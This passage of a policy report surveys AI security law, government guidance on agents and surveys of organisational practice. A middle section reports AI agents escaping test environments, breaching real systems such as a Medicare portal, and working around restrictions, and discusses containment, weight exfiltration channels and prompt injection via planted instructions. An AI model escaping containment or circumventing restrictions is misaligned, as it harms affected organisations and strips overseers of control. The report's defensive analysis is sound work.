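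Many AI systems fall outside the high-risk category. According to a recital of the Act, components used only for cyber-security do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. Article 15 would therefore not normally apply to the two security products that researchers fooled in 2019, a malware detector and an email filter. Nor would it apply to an office assistant like Microsoft 365 Copilot, unless somebody used it for one of the listed purposes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, should cover many of these systems from December 2027.

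One set of binding rules in the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. In practice, this turns the advice on guarding model weights into a legal duty for these companies. The rules place no such duty on hospitals, banks and other users, and the Act will mostly affect them through what their suppliers do.

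Once the high-risk rules apply, providers that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

### The cyber strategies, read again

The successors to the American, British and European plans in force in 2019 give AI more room, though seldom much detail.

Britain made the clearest change. Its December 2021 strategy, unlike the one from 2016, lists AI among the technologies vital to the country's power in cyberspace. In a single sentence, the entry mentions both the need to secure AI systems and the use of AI to improve security, for example by monitoring networks. The strategy came out a year before ChatGPT, which suggests that officials noticed the problem before language models became popular.

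In the United States, the Biden administration's strategy of March 2023 listed AI among the technologies whose security needed more research. The Trump administration's strategy of March 2026 promises to secure AI systems and the data centres behind them, and to quickly adopt AI tools, including agents, for defending networks and disrupting attackers. It is only a few pages long and leaves details such as how to protect a model from poisoning to the agencies.

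The EU's December 2020 strategy treats AI mainly as a tool for cyber-security. Its best-known proposal was a network of monitoring centres across Europe that would use AI to spot attacks early. It also proposed building security into key technologies such as AI, but gave little detail on what that would involve.

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 did not address AI, an omission the AI Act has partly corrected. A high-risk AI system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act will count as meeting the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the certificate covers them. This puts pressure on whoever writes the certification schemes to address attacks on models. The Commission's January 2026 proposal to replace the Cybersecurity Act mainly covers other matters, such as risky foreign suppliers, faster certification and a larger role for ENISA.

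Governments tend to address the use of AI in attacks through alerts. CISA issued one on 30 November 2026 about software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA found these programs use familiar techniques and exploit familiar weaknesses, but work faster and against more organisations. The next day, the FBI publicised a six-step plan for defenders. If the techniques are familiar, most of the countermeasures are too, and ordinary security teams can take on this kind of AI risk without learning about adversarial examples.

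### Advice on agents

In 2026, agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States turned to AI agents with joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition is dated July. The guidance is for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and is not binding.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Before automating a repetitive task, organisations should consider simplifying or dropping it, since that may be safer than giving it to an agent. The agencies group the risks under five headings: the agent's privileges, its design and configuration, its behaviour, the structure of the whole system, and accountability when something goes wrong.

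Many of the agents on sale would fail this test. An assistant that reads and answers a company's mail necessarily handles sensitive material. The advice also fits poorly with the American strategy of the same year, because defending a government network is not obviously a low-risk task. CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) helped write the advice and would presumably be among the first to use such agents.

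Britain's NCSC published its own interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The NCSC recommends that organisations first ask how much autonomy a system needs. For riskier uses, they should run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the resources the task requires, and block unapproved network connections. Each agent should have its own identity and, where possible, short-lived passwords or keys. A named person should be responsible for it, and staff should be able to halt it immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

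The NCSC also warned organisations not to rely only on a model's internal safeguards, because attackers and agents can get round them. The tests in which adaptive attackers broke most published defences support this warning. Formal guidance will later replace the August advice.

On 12 November, Australia's cyber-security authorities addressed a narrower problem in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which covers tests of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. These tests are themselves dangerous because testers may have to give an agent tools, credentials and a network, and may switch off the model's safeguards to see its full ability.

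The Australian advice concerns the "harness", the controls, monitoring and supporting software around the model during a test. Testers should work out in advance how the agent could misuse each tool and permission, use credentials they can revoke quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. The document leaves out agents in everyday use, which the joint guidance covers.

### When the AI is the source of the harm

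The Australian advice is mainly about protecting outsiders from a model, and has little to do with protecting the model itself. Until recently, officials mostly defined an AI incident as one in which the AI system was harmed. According to SecurityWeek, CISA's first exercise for AI incidents, held in June 2024, concentrated on events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables, or of the information in them.

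That was still roughly the position in May 2026. At a NIST workshop that month, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, noted that AI can be the target of an incident or can deceive people on behalf of an attacker or a defender. The working definition that NIST shared with CISA fitted incidents in which AI is the target.

That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. Nobody has counted them, partly because monitoring was weak.

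Two of the cases show how this affected people outside the companies. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

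In mid-October, NIST, the NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. "Super intelligence", or SI, had become the US government's preferred term for AI, and the NIST centre involved had changed its name to match. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaks the limits set by its operator by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber-security incident a system or its information is the target.

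The agencies grouped the practices by stage:

| Stage | What companies should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical limits on agents; get staff and procedures ready |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; make sure the monitoring works and is itself secure |
| Respond | Gather and keep evidence; contain the agent or shut it down |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before starting again |
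| Report | Work with those affected; tell the government; inform the public |

Much of the detail is familiar from ordinary security, such as giving agents as little access as possible and running drills. Other parts are new. Companies should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. They should look for places where an agent could leave something behind for later or communicate without permission, and especially for any channel through which it could copy a model's weights. Security teams used to guard the weights against thieves and disloyal employees, but these measures guard against an agent working inside the company.

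Johnson reports that the agencies also warned against leaving the monitoring entirely to other AI systems. Earlier that month, Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, had told Congress that leading companies did almost exactly this, because agents produce more records than people can read. The agencies also want companies to bring in independent auditors. Critics had complained that Anthropic and OpenAI relied too heavily on a few small organisations, including METR, rather than on established security firms.

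The definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection. If an attacker's planted text or a deliberate backdoor makes an agent misbehave, the agencies treat the action as instructed, though by the wrong person. This separates the security of AI from the newer problem of agents taking actions that nobody instructed, but the distinction may be hard to apply during an incident. If an agent copies a customer database to an unknown server, it may have followed an instruction hidden in a web page, or it may have copied the data as a convenient way to finish its task. The network log could look the same in both cases, so investigators would have to establish the cause before they knew what kind of incident they had.

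The two problems share many remedies. An agent that cannot reach the customer database can't leak it, regardless of what prompted the attempt. Approved lists of connections, short-lived credentials and a working off switch also help with both. These measures don't address attacks that leave the agent's permissions unchanged. A hospital can't use them to detect poisoned training data, and they don't stop a rival from copying a model through thousands of ordinary queries. If security teams come to equate "AI security" with "rogue agents", they could neglect those older attacks again.

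The incidents do not explain the whole change, because officials were already moving towards a wider meaning. The Homeland Security guidelines of 2024 covered failures of design, and the AI Action Plan of 2025 recommended preparing for AI systems to fail. The NIST workshop took place in May, before companies had disclosed most of the cases. Its findings, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), grouped attacks on AI systems with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and NIST plans to update its general advice on incidents. The summer added urgency and a set of cases in which an agent had targeted somebody else's computers with no attacker involved.

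### Should the advice be binding?

The ten practices are voluntary. In a December opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objected that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed".

The objection has merit. The practices are mainly for the companies whose agents might escape, although NSA (2026) encouraged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt them. The practices include working with affected parties and notifying the government, but they give an organisation no right to be told that an agent has broken into its website. Data-breach laws may not close this gap, because they usually require the organisation that held the data to give notice, and that organisation may not know about the breach. In the Medicare case, about three months passed.

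There is still a reasonable case for keeping the advice voluntary. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out the practices, and researchers have broken so many published defences that a list of compulsory ones could soon be out of date. Advice can also be issued faster than law. The practices appeared within months of the incidents, whereas the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and its last rules for high-risk systems will apply in 2028. The EU also had to postpone the duty in Article 15 at the last moment because the standards that explain it were not ready.

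Another argument is that companies may look less hard for problems if they expect a fine for every one they report. The public knows about the summer's escapes largely because the companies involved disclosed them. Aviation has long dealt with this by requiring accidents to be reported while protecting pilots who voluntarily report close calls. A similar arrangement would be possible for AI, since the October practices already distinguish control incidents from near-misses.

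Voluntary advice can also become a practical requirement without a new law. A customer can put it into a contract, an insurer can ask about it, and a court may one day use it to judge whether a company was careless. This takes time, and it helps large customers more than bystanders, who have no contract with the company whose AI agent broke into their systems.

The case for voluntary rules rests mostly on technical controls, because nobody yet knows which methods will last. It is much weaker for reporting. Companies could be required to keep records of what an agent did, and to tell an organisation promptly if the agent broke into its systems, before anyone has solved adversarial examples or prompt injection. California and the EU already require a small number of large developers to make some reports to the authorities. Requiring companies to tell victims directly would go further, and would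 place very little burden on a careful company.

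## What surveys show organisations doing (2024 to 2026)

Most of the advice to organisations that use AI is voluntary, and surveys are the simplest way to find out whether they follow it. The British government and several other bodies have run such surveys since 2024, with very different results. In late 2025, 24% of British businesses that used or were considering AI had security practices for it. In a worldwide survey of executives published a few weeks later, 64% of organisations had a process for checking the security of their AI tools. Both figures can be right, because the surveys used different questions and covered different organisations.

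### Britain's first survey

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned an early survey devoted to the security of AI systems, the *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024). The research firm IFF interviewed 350 businesses by telephone in January and February 2024, 50 in each of seven industry groups such as manufacturing, finance and health. All of them used AI or planned to. The interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for cyber-security, who was sometimes the head of IT and sometimes the office manager.

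Of the 350 businesses, 239 already used AI, most often ChatGPT. Of these 239, 40% said they had security measures specifically for their AI, 47% said they did not, and 13% were unsure. The 350 businesses were fairly careful about security in general, and 72% had a formal policy on cyber risks.

Businesses that had bought ready-made AI products were less likely to have practices for them (31%) than those that had paid another company to develop AI for them (63%). Only 35 businesses were in the second group, so the gap is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that a company has to discuss what a system will do and which data it will use when it commissions one, but not when it signs up for a chatbot, and somebody may raise security during that discussion.

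The sample was not representative, as DSIT acknowledges. Businesses with fewer than ten employees accounted for 39% of the interviews but are about 81% of British employers. DSIT considered weighting the answers to correct for this, but decided the weights would be too large for such a small sample. Only 3% of the businesses IFF called completed an interview, partly because many did not use AI and so did not qualify.

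Those that took part were also unusually active in security. A third had paid for or carried out penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a company's systems, compared with 11% in the government's general survey the year before. The 40% figure is therefore probably too high for British businesses that used AI at the time.

### What counted as a practice

DSIT also asked for a description of these practices. The question went to 150 businesses that had some or intended to have them:

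| Practice | Share of the 150 businesses |
|---|---|
| Could not say | 29% |
| "Firewalls for AI" | 27% |
| Not sharing personal data with third parties | 19% |
| Using an external provider | 9% |
| Logins and passwords | 7% |
| Policies on use | 7% |
| Protection built into the software | 6% |
| AI products that detect attacks | 5% |
| Data protection risk assessment | 5% |
| Staff training in cyber-security | 2% |

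An ordinary firewall controls network traffic, and would let through an email containing instructions planted for an AI assistant because the email arrives by a permitted route. Some companies now sell prompt filters as "AI firewalls", but it is unclear how many respondents meant these. The 5% who named products that detect attacks were describing AI used for security, rather than measures to secure AI. None of DSIT's categories covers testing a model against attacks or checking its training data.

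Some of the 29% who could not describe the practices did not work in IT, so the practices may well have existed. But if the same share applied to the current users alone, only about 28% of them both had a practice and could describe it.

Some businesses without practices explained that they had not thought about it or did not know enough (14%), or that they did not use AI for anything sensitive (also 14%). Others said they used AI too little to need special measures (11%) or that their general security covered it (10%). Several of these reasons are sensible. A firm that uses a chatbot only to polish its advertisements, and gives it no access to anything else, may need little more than a rule about what staff may paste into it.

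### Why 40% and 24% do not show a decline

DSIT returned to the subject in its yearly *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The research company Ipsos selected businesses at random, interviewed 2,112 of them between August and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match British businesses by size, industry and region. These methods make the survey the best guide to what ordinary companies do.

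About 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools, another 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Ipsos asked these three groups whether they had cyber-security practices to manage the risks of using AI. 24% said they did, 38% said they didn't but might add some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to add any. Charities gave similar answers, with 27% saying they had such practices.

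At first sight, the share of businesses securing their AI had fallen from 40% to 24% in less than two years. But the 40% covers only businesses that already used AI, whereas the 24% also covers businesses that were still thinking about it and had little to secure. For a fairer comparison, the 2024 figure needs the same kind of base. Forty per cent of 239 users is about 96 businesses, and as a share of all 350 this gives

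$$\frac{0.40 \times 239}{350} \approx \frac{96}{350} \approx 27\%.$$

The 27% figure is a minimum because it counts none of the 111 businesses planning to use AI as already having security practices for it. Nobody can check whether any did, because DSIT asked them only what they would have in place once the AI was running. Half said they would have practices, and if all of these had already introduced them, the figure would be 43%. The true figure is probably close to 27%, since few companies protect a system before they have it.

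The two surveys differ in other ways too:

| | 2024 survey | 2025/2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses interviewed | 350, all using or planning AI | 2,112 of all kinds |
| Industries | Selected ones | Nearly all |
| Weighted to match British businesses | No | Yes |
| Trial use of AI counted as | Using AI | Adopting AI |
| Ways to say no | "No" | "No, but we may" or "no, and no plans" |
| Yes, among current users | 40% | Not published |
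| Yes, among users and prospective users | About 27% | 24% |

The remaining gap of three points could easily be due to chance. Even if the 2024 sample had been random, its margin of error would be about five points. The later survey's margin is roughly four points, judging from the margins DSIT publishes for the whole sample.

The overrepresentation of larger companies in the 2024 sample could also explain the gap. Only 31% of the smallest businesses that used AI had practices for it. If these businesses made up 39% of the users, as they did of the whole sample, about 46% of the larger users must have reported having them. Weighting the smallest businesses at their true share of 81% lowers the figure for all users to about 34%, and for users and planners together to 23%. This rough correction removes the decline.

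The wording may also have affected the results. The 2025 survey offered the answer "no, but we may", which is easier to admit to than a plain no. Someone with only a vague policy might have said yes in the first survey and chosen this answer in the second.

The two surveys therefore show no sign of progress and no good evidence of a decline, even though the British government published its code of practice on AI security between them and attacks on language models became regular news. The figures could improve if the 38% who said they may act within a year do so. But half of the planners in 2024 also expected to have practices, and saying "may" is a weaker commitment than that.

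Small businesses neglect security in general, and their AI is insecure largely for the same reasons as their laptops. Only 30% of all businesses in the later survey had assessed their cyber risks in the past year, and 19% had trained staff who did not work in security, so 24% is unremarkable. Earlier interviews had suggested that data scientists and security staff seldom talked to one another, but a business with six employees usually has neither.

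### What executives report

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports more encouraging results. The share of surveyed organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the survey for 2025 to 64% a year later. The Forum sees this as evidence that organisations are starting to manage AI securely.

About 800 people in some 90 countries answered the 2026 survey. The largest group were chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives in charge of an organisation's security, a post that many small businesses don't have. The Forum describes employers with up to 1,000 staff as "small", while DSIT counts a business with 250 staff as large. The two surveys therefore hardly overlap, and large organisations can have made great progress even if small businesses have made none.

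The 64% combines the 40% that review their AI tools periodically and the 24% that review them only once. A single review misses later changes, and AI products change often. A supplier may replace the model inside a product, or give an assistant access to the user's calendar, after the customer has approved it. If the executives who said yes in 2025 were thinking of regular reviews, the comparable figure for 2026 is 40%, which is hardly an increase. If they were also counting single checks, the increase is large.

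Large organisations probably examine AI tools more often than they used to. The respondents are not a random sample of organisations, and executives have some reason to overstate what their own organisations do, but these problems affected both years, so they cannot easily explain the 27-point increase.

Executives' main concerns about generative AI have also changed. The share who chose data leaks rose from 22% to 34% in a year, while the share who chose attackers' growing abilities fell from 47% to 29%. Executives were thus paying less attention to attackers' use of AI and more to the AI in their own organisations. Many leaks involve no attacker, though. An employee can cause one by pasting a contract into a public chatbot.

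### AI for security is still ahead

In the same survey, 77% of organisations used AI for cyber-security, mostly to detect phishing (52%), respond to intrusions and unusual activity (46%) or analyse users' behaviour (40%). The old imbalance between using AI for defence and protecting it has narrowed but not disappeared. Only 64% of organisations had a process for assessing AI tools, so between 13% and 36% used AI for defence without such a process, depending on how far the two groups overlap.

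These organisations have installed the kind of system that Taddeo and colleagues warned about in 2019, a defence that itself needs protection, but they have no procedure for checking it. The 77% also counts any use, while an adequate check would have to cover every tool. The 64% would still include an organisation that examined its new chatbot but not its new intrusion detector.

A survey of security staff shows a similar enthusiasm for AI. The SANS Institute, an American company that trains security staff, published *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* in July 2026, with commercial sponsors. The survey covered 536 IT and security professionals, according to OODA Loop's *The best defense against AI attacks*. The share using AI actively in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, according to WICPA (2026), an American accountants' association. But only 27% called their use of it mature,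 and most were still testing it or using it in a supporting role.

Meanwhile, 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45%. Two-thirds said AI advice had misled them at least once in the past year. Some of these failures may have been attacks, but most were probably ordinary mistakes, and the people who received the bad advice could rarely have told the difference. Whatever the cause, these errors are a reason to be cautious about relying on such tools.

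The British organisations that Ipsos interviewed had gone less far, and most said they did not use AI for defence. Ipsos conducted these 44 interviews, each about an hour long, with organisations of all sizes as a follow-up to its survey. One small firm said it would want an AI security product to have something like an accountant's qualification before giving it access to the firm's spreadsheets. There is no representative figure for British businesses as a whole. DSIT had drafted a question on AI and defence but dropped it after testing it on eight organisations, because the answers seemed of limited use and the questionnaire was already long.

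The interviewees talked mostly about where their data would go. One charity had chosen what it called "closed-source" AI to keep information inside the organisation. A small utility or production company had only one AI system, a website chatbot it had restricted so heavily that using it was "like talking to our website". The company presented the restrictions as caution about a new technology, but they also protect well against prompt injection. The published account of what the organisations said about AI does not mention poisoning or prompt injection.

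### Agents and the people responsible for them

Few businesses can restrict an AI agent this tightly, because people buy agents to act for them. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without a person's approval, but only 49% can audit everything their agents do. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act without approval and cannot audit everything they do. After an incident, these organisations might be unable to tell whether an agent had followed a planted instruction or made a mistake.

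Letting agents act alone is not always careless. An agent that sorts incoming invoices into folders without approval may cause little harm, unlike one that pays them, but a single percentage for agents that act alone covers both. Decision-makers still seem uneasy. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. When asked about approval and control, 87% pointed to a gap.

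In the summer of 2026, Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals in more detail about which parts of an AI system organisations protect. Zeltser teaches at the SANS Institute, and Yu created a widely used chart for planning cyber defences. They asked whether each kind of AI asset had a "dedicated" control, meaning one set up for that asset in particular (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*).

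Three assets that agents depend on were the least likely to have one:

- the orchestration layer, the software that connects the model to tools and data;
- runtime data, meaning the prompts, retrieved documents and memory that the agent works from;
- the agent's identity, meaning the credentials it uses to reach other systems.

Prompt injection enters through runtime data, and the orchestration layer and credentials determine what it can do next. The respondents knew about this weakness, since runtime data and agents' identities were also the assets they most often named as their biggest worry. They were better informed than most of the organisations Microsoft interviewed in 2020, which had not known about attacks on AI systems, but their protections had not yet caught up.

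An asset without a dedicated control may still be protected. For example, an organisation's existing limits on how long credentials last and what they give access to may already cover agents' credentials. Zeltser advises checking whether existing tools cover an asset before buying a new one. But an ordinary tool may not detect an instruction hidden in a retrieved document, so a general control is more likely to be enough for an agent's identity than for its runtime data.

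The CISO or a central security team was mainly accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared accountability and none had the main responsibility, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was accountable. This last group was about twice as likely as respondents whose CISO was accountable to report no dedicated control for any AI asset.

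Zeltser suggests that these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. This seems likely, though the group is small and the link does not show that naming an owner would lead to controls. An organisation that uses little AI may need neither. Still, the finding fits the older interviews, in which responsibility was also unclear. That problem has become less common, but about a quarter of the organisations in this survey still had no main owner for AI security.

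The sample probably makes organisations look better prepared than they are. The SANS Institute (2026) invited security professionals to take part, and those who volunteered for a survey on AI security presumably cared about the subject more than most. Zeltser and Yu also promote their own framework for organising AI defences, but they have published the questions and data, so others can check their conclusions.

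### Demand for AI security

The market for AI security products is large enough to be confusing. In its invitation, the SANS Institute complained that every supplier at the year's security conferences claimed to do "AI security", but hardly any two meant the same thing by it. One might sell a prompt filter, and another an AI tool for detecting intruders.

Zeltser and Yu found that organisations most often secured AI with general security tools and procedures they already had. Security features built into AI and cloud services were the next most common, followed by controls the organisations had made themselves and, last, products designed specifically for AI security. This order is reasonable for an organisation with limited money, because many attacks on AI still depend on stolen passwords and excessive permissions, but it also leaves much of the security to AI suppliers.

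British buyers were putting little pressure on those suppliers. In the 2024 survey, DSIT asked all 350 businesses which security features they expected AI companies to build into their products. Thirty-nine per cent expected none in particular and 33% did not know. Eleven per cent mentioned privacy and data protection, and only 2% mentioned protection against hacking. These businesses may have expected a secure product without being able to list its features, as most car buyers do. But unlike car makers, who have to meet safety standards before they can sell a car, AI companies had hardly any security standards to meet in early 2024.

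The later survey shows the same habit with software in general. Thirty-eight per cent of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought it from established companies. Only 15% had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Among large businesses, 48% had done so, and the share requiring suppliers to hold a security certificate had risen from 21% to 41% in a year. If customers do make suppliers take AI security more seriously, those customers will probably be large businesses, and small buyers of the same products will benefit too.

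Many of the other figures on demand come from vendors. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500 security professionals, reports that encryption, governance and secure deployment are becoming common, but that testing models against attacks, monitoring them while they run and preparing for AI incidents are "uneven". HiddenLayer sells protection for AI models and so gains from reporting gaps in these areas. This is a reason not to rely on its report alone, although Zeltser and Yu found something similar.

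### Having a process and being secure

All these surveys record what people say about their own organisations, and colleagues do not always agree. In a summary of its key findings, the SANS Institute (2026) writes that half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal programme for governing AI, while practitioners disagreed. An organisation may have a written policy that the staff meant to follow it have never seen. Surveys like the Forum's, which rely heavily on senior people, would count that policy as a process.

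DSIT can compare several levels of evidence about ordinary security. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, covers five basic kinds of protection, including firewalls and software updates. In the 2025/2026 survey, 24% of businesses said they had measures in all five areas. Five per cent reported holding the certificate, and 2% the stricter version, for which an outside assessor tests the systems. Many uncertified businesses may be just as well protected, but nobody has checked. For AI, the survey records only whether businesses say they have measures, and a business can answer yes if its only measure is a single rule about passwords.

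Even a thorough security assessment may not stop an attack. Suppose two companies used Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025, and only one had carefully assessed its security. The EchoLeak flaw would have exposed both, because it was in Microsoft's own software, and Microsoft's fix would have protected both. The careful company would have been better off only if its assessment had led it to limit which documents Copilot could read. Surveys that count assessments don't measure whether they led to such limits.

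IBM's figures come closest to linking controls with actual attacks. IBM, which sells security software and consulting, sponsors a yearly study of data breaches that the Ponemon Institute carries out. In the 2025 edition, 13% of 600 organisations that had suffered a breach said that it had involved their AI models or applications. Of these, 97% lacked proper controls on access to their AI. That 97% describes only about 78 organisations, and judging whether access controls help would require the same figure for organisations whose AI had not been attacked. If 97% of those also lacked such controls, the controls would have made no visible difference.

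The British survey also cannot show how often attackers target AI. DSIT read respondents a list of incidents that included ransomware, phishing, hacked bank accounts and eavesdropping on video calls, but not attacks on AI. A business whose AI assistant had forwarded its files to a stranger might have reported unauthorised access or "any other types" of attack, or nothing if it had not noticed. Researchers have too few recorded incidents to test whether businesses with AI security practices suffer fewer of them.

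Interviewers could replace questions about "practices" with more specific ones, such as whether the company's AI assistant can send a message to an outside address without anyone's approval. A manager could check this in a few minutes, and the answer would be more informative about the risk than whether the company has a policy.

In the British survey, 22% of businesses had tested their staff in the past year, for instance with fake phishing emails. A company could also test its AI assistant this way, by sending it an email containing a harmless planted instruction. None of these surveys includes figures on how many assistants would follow such an instruction.
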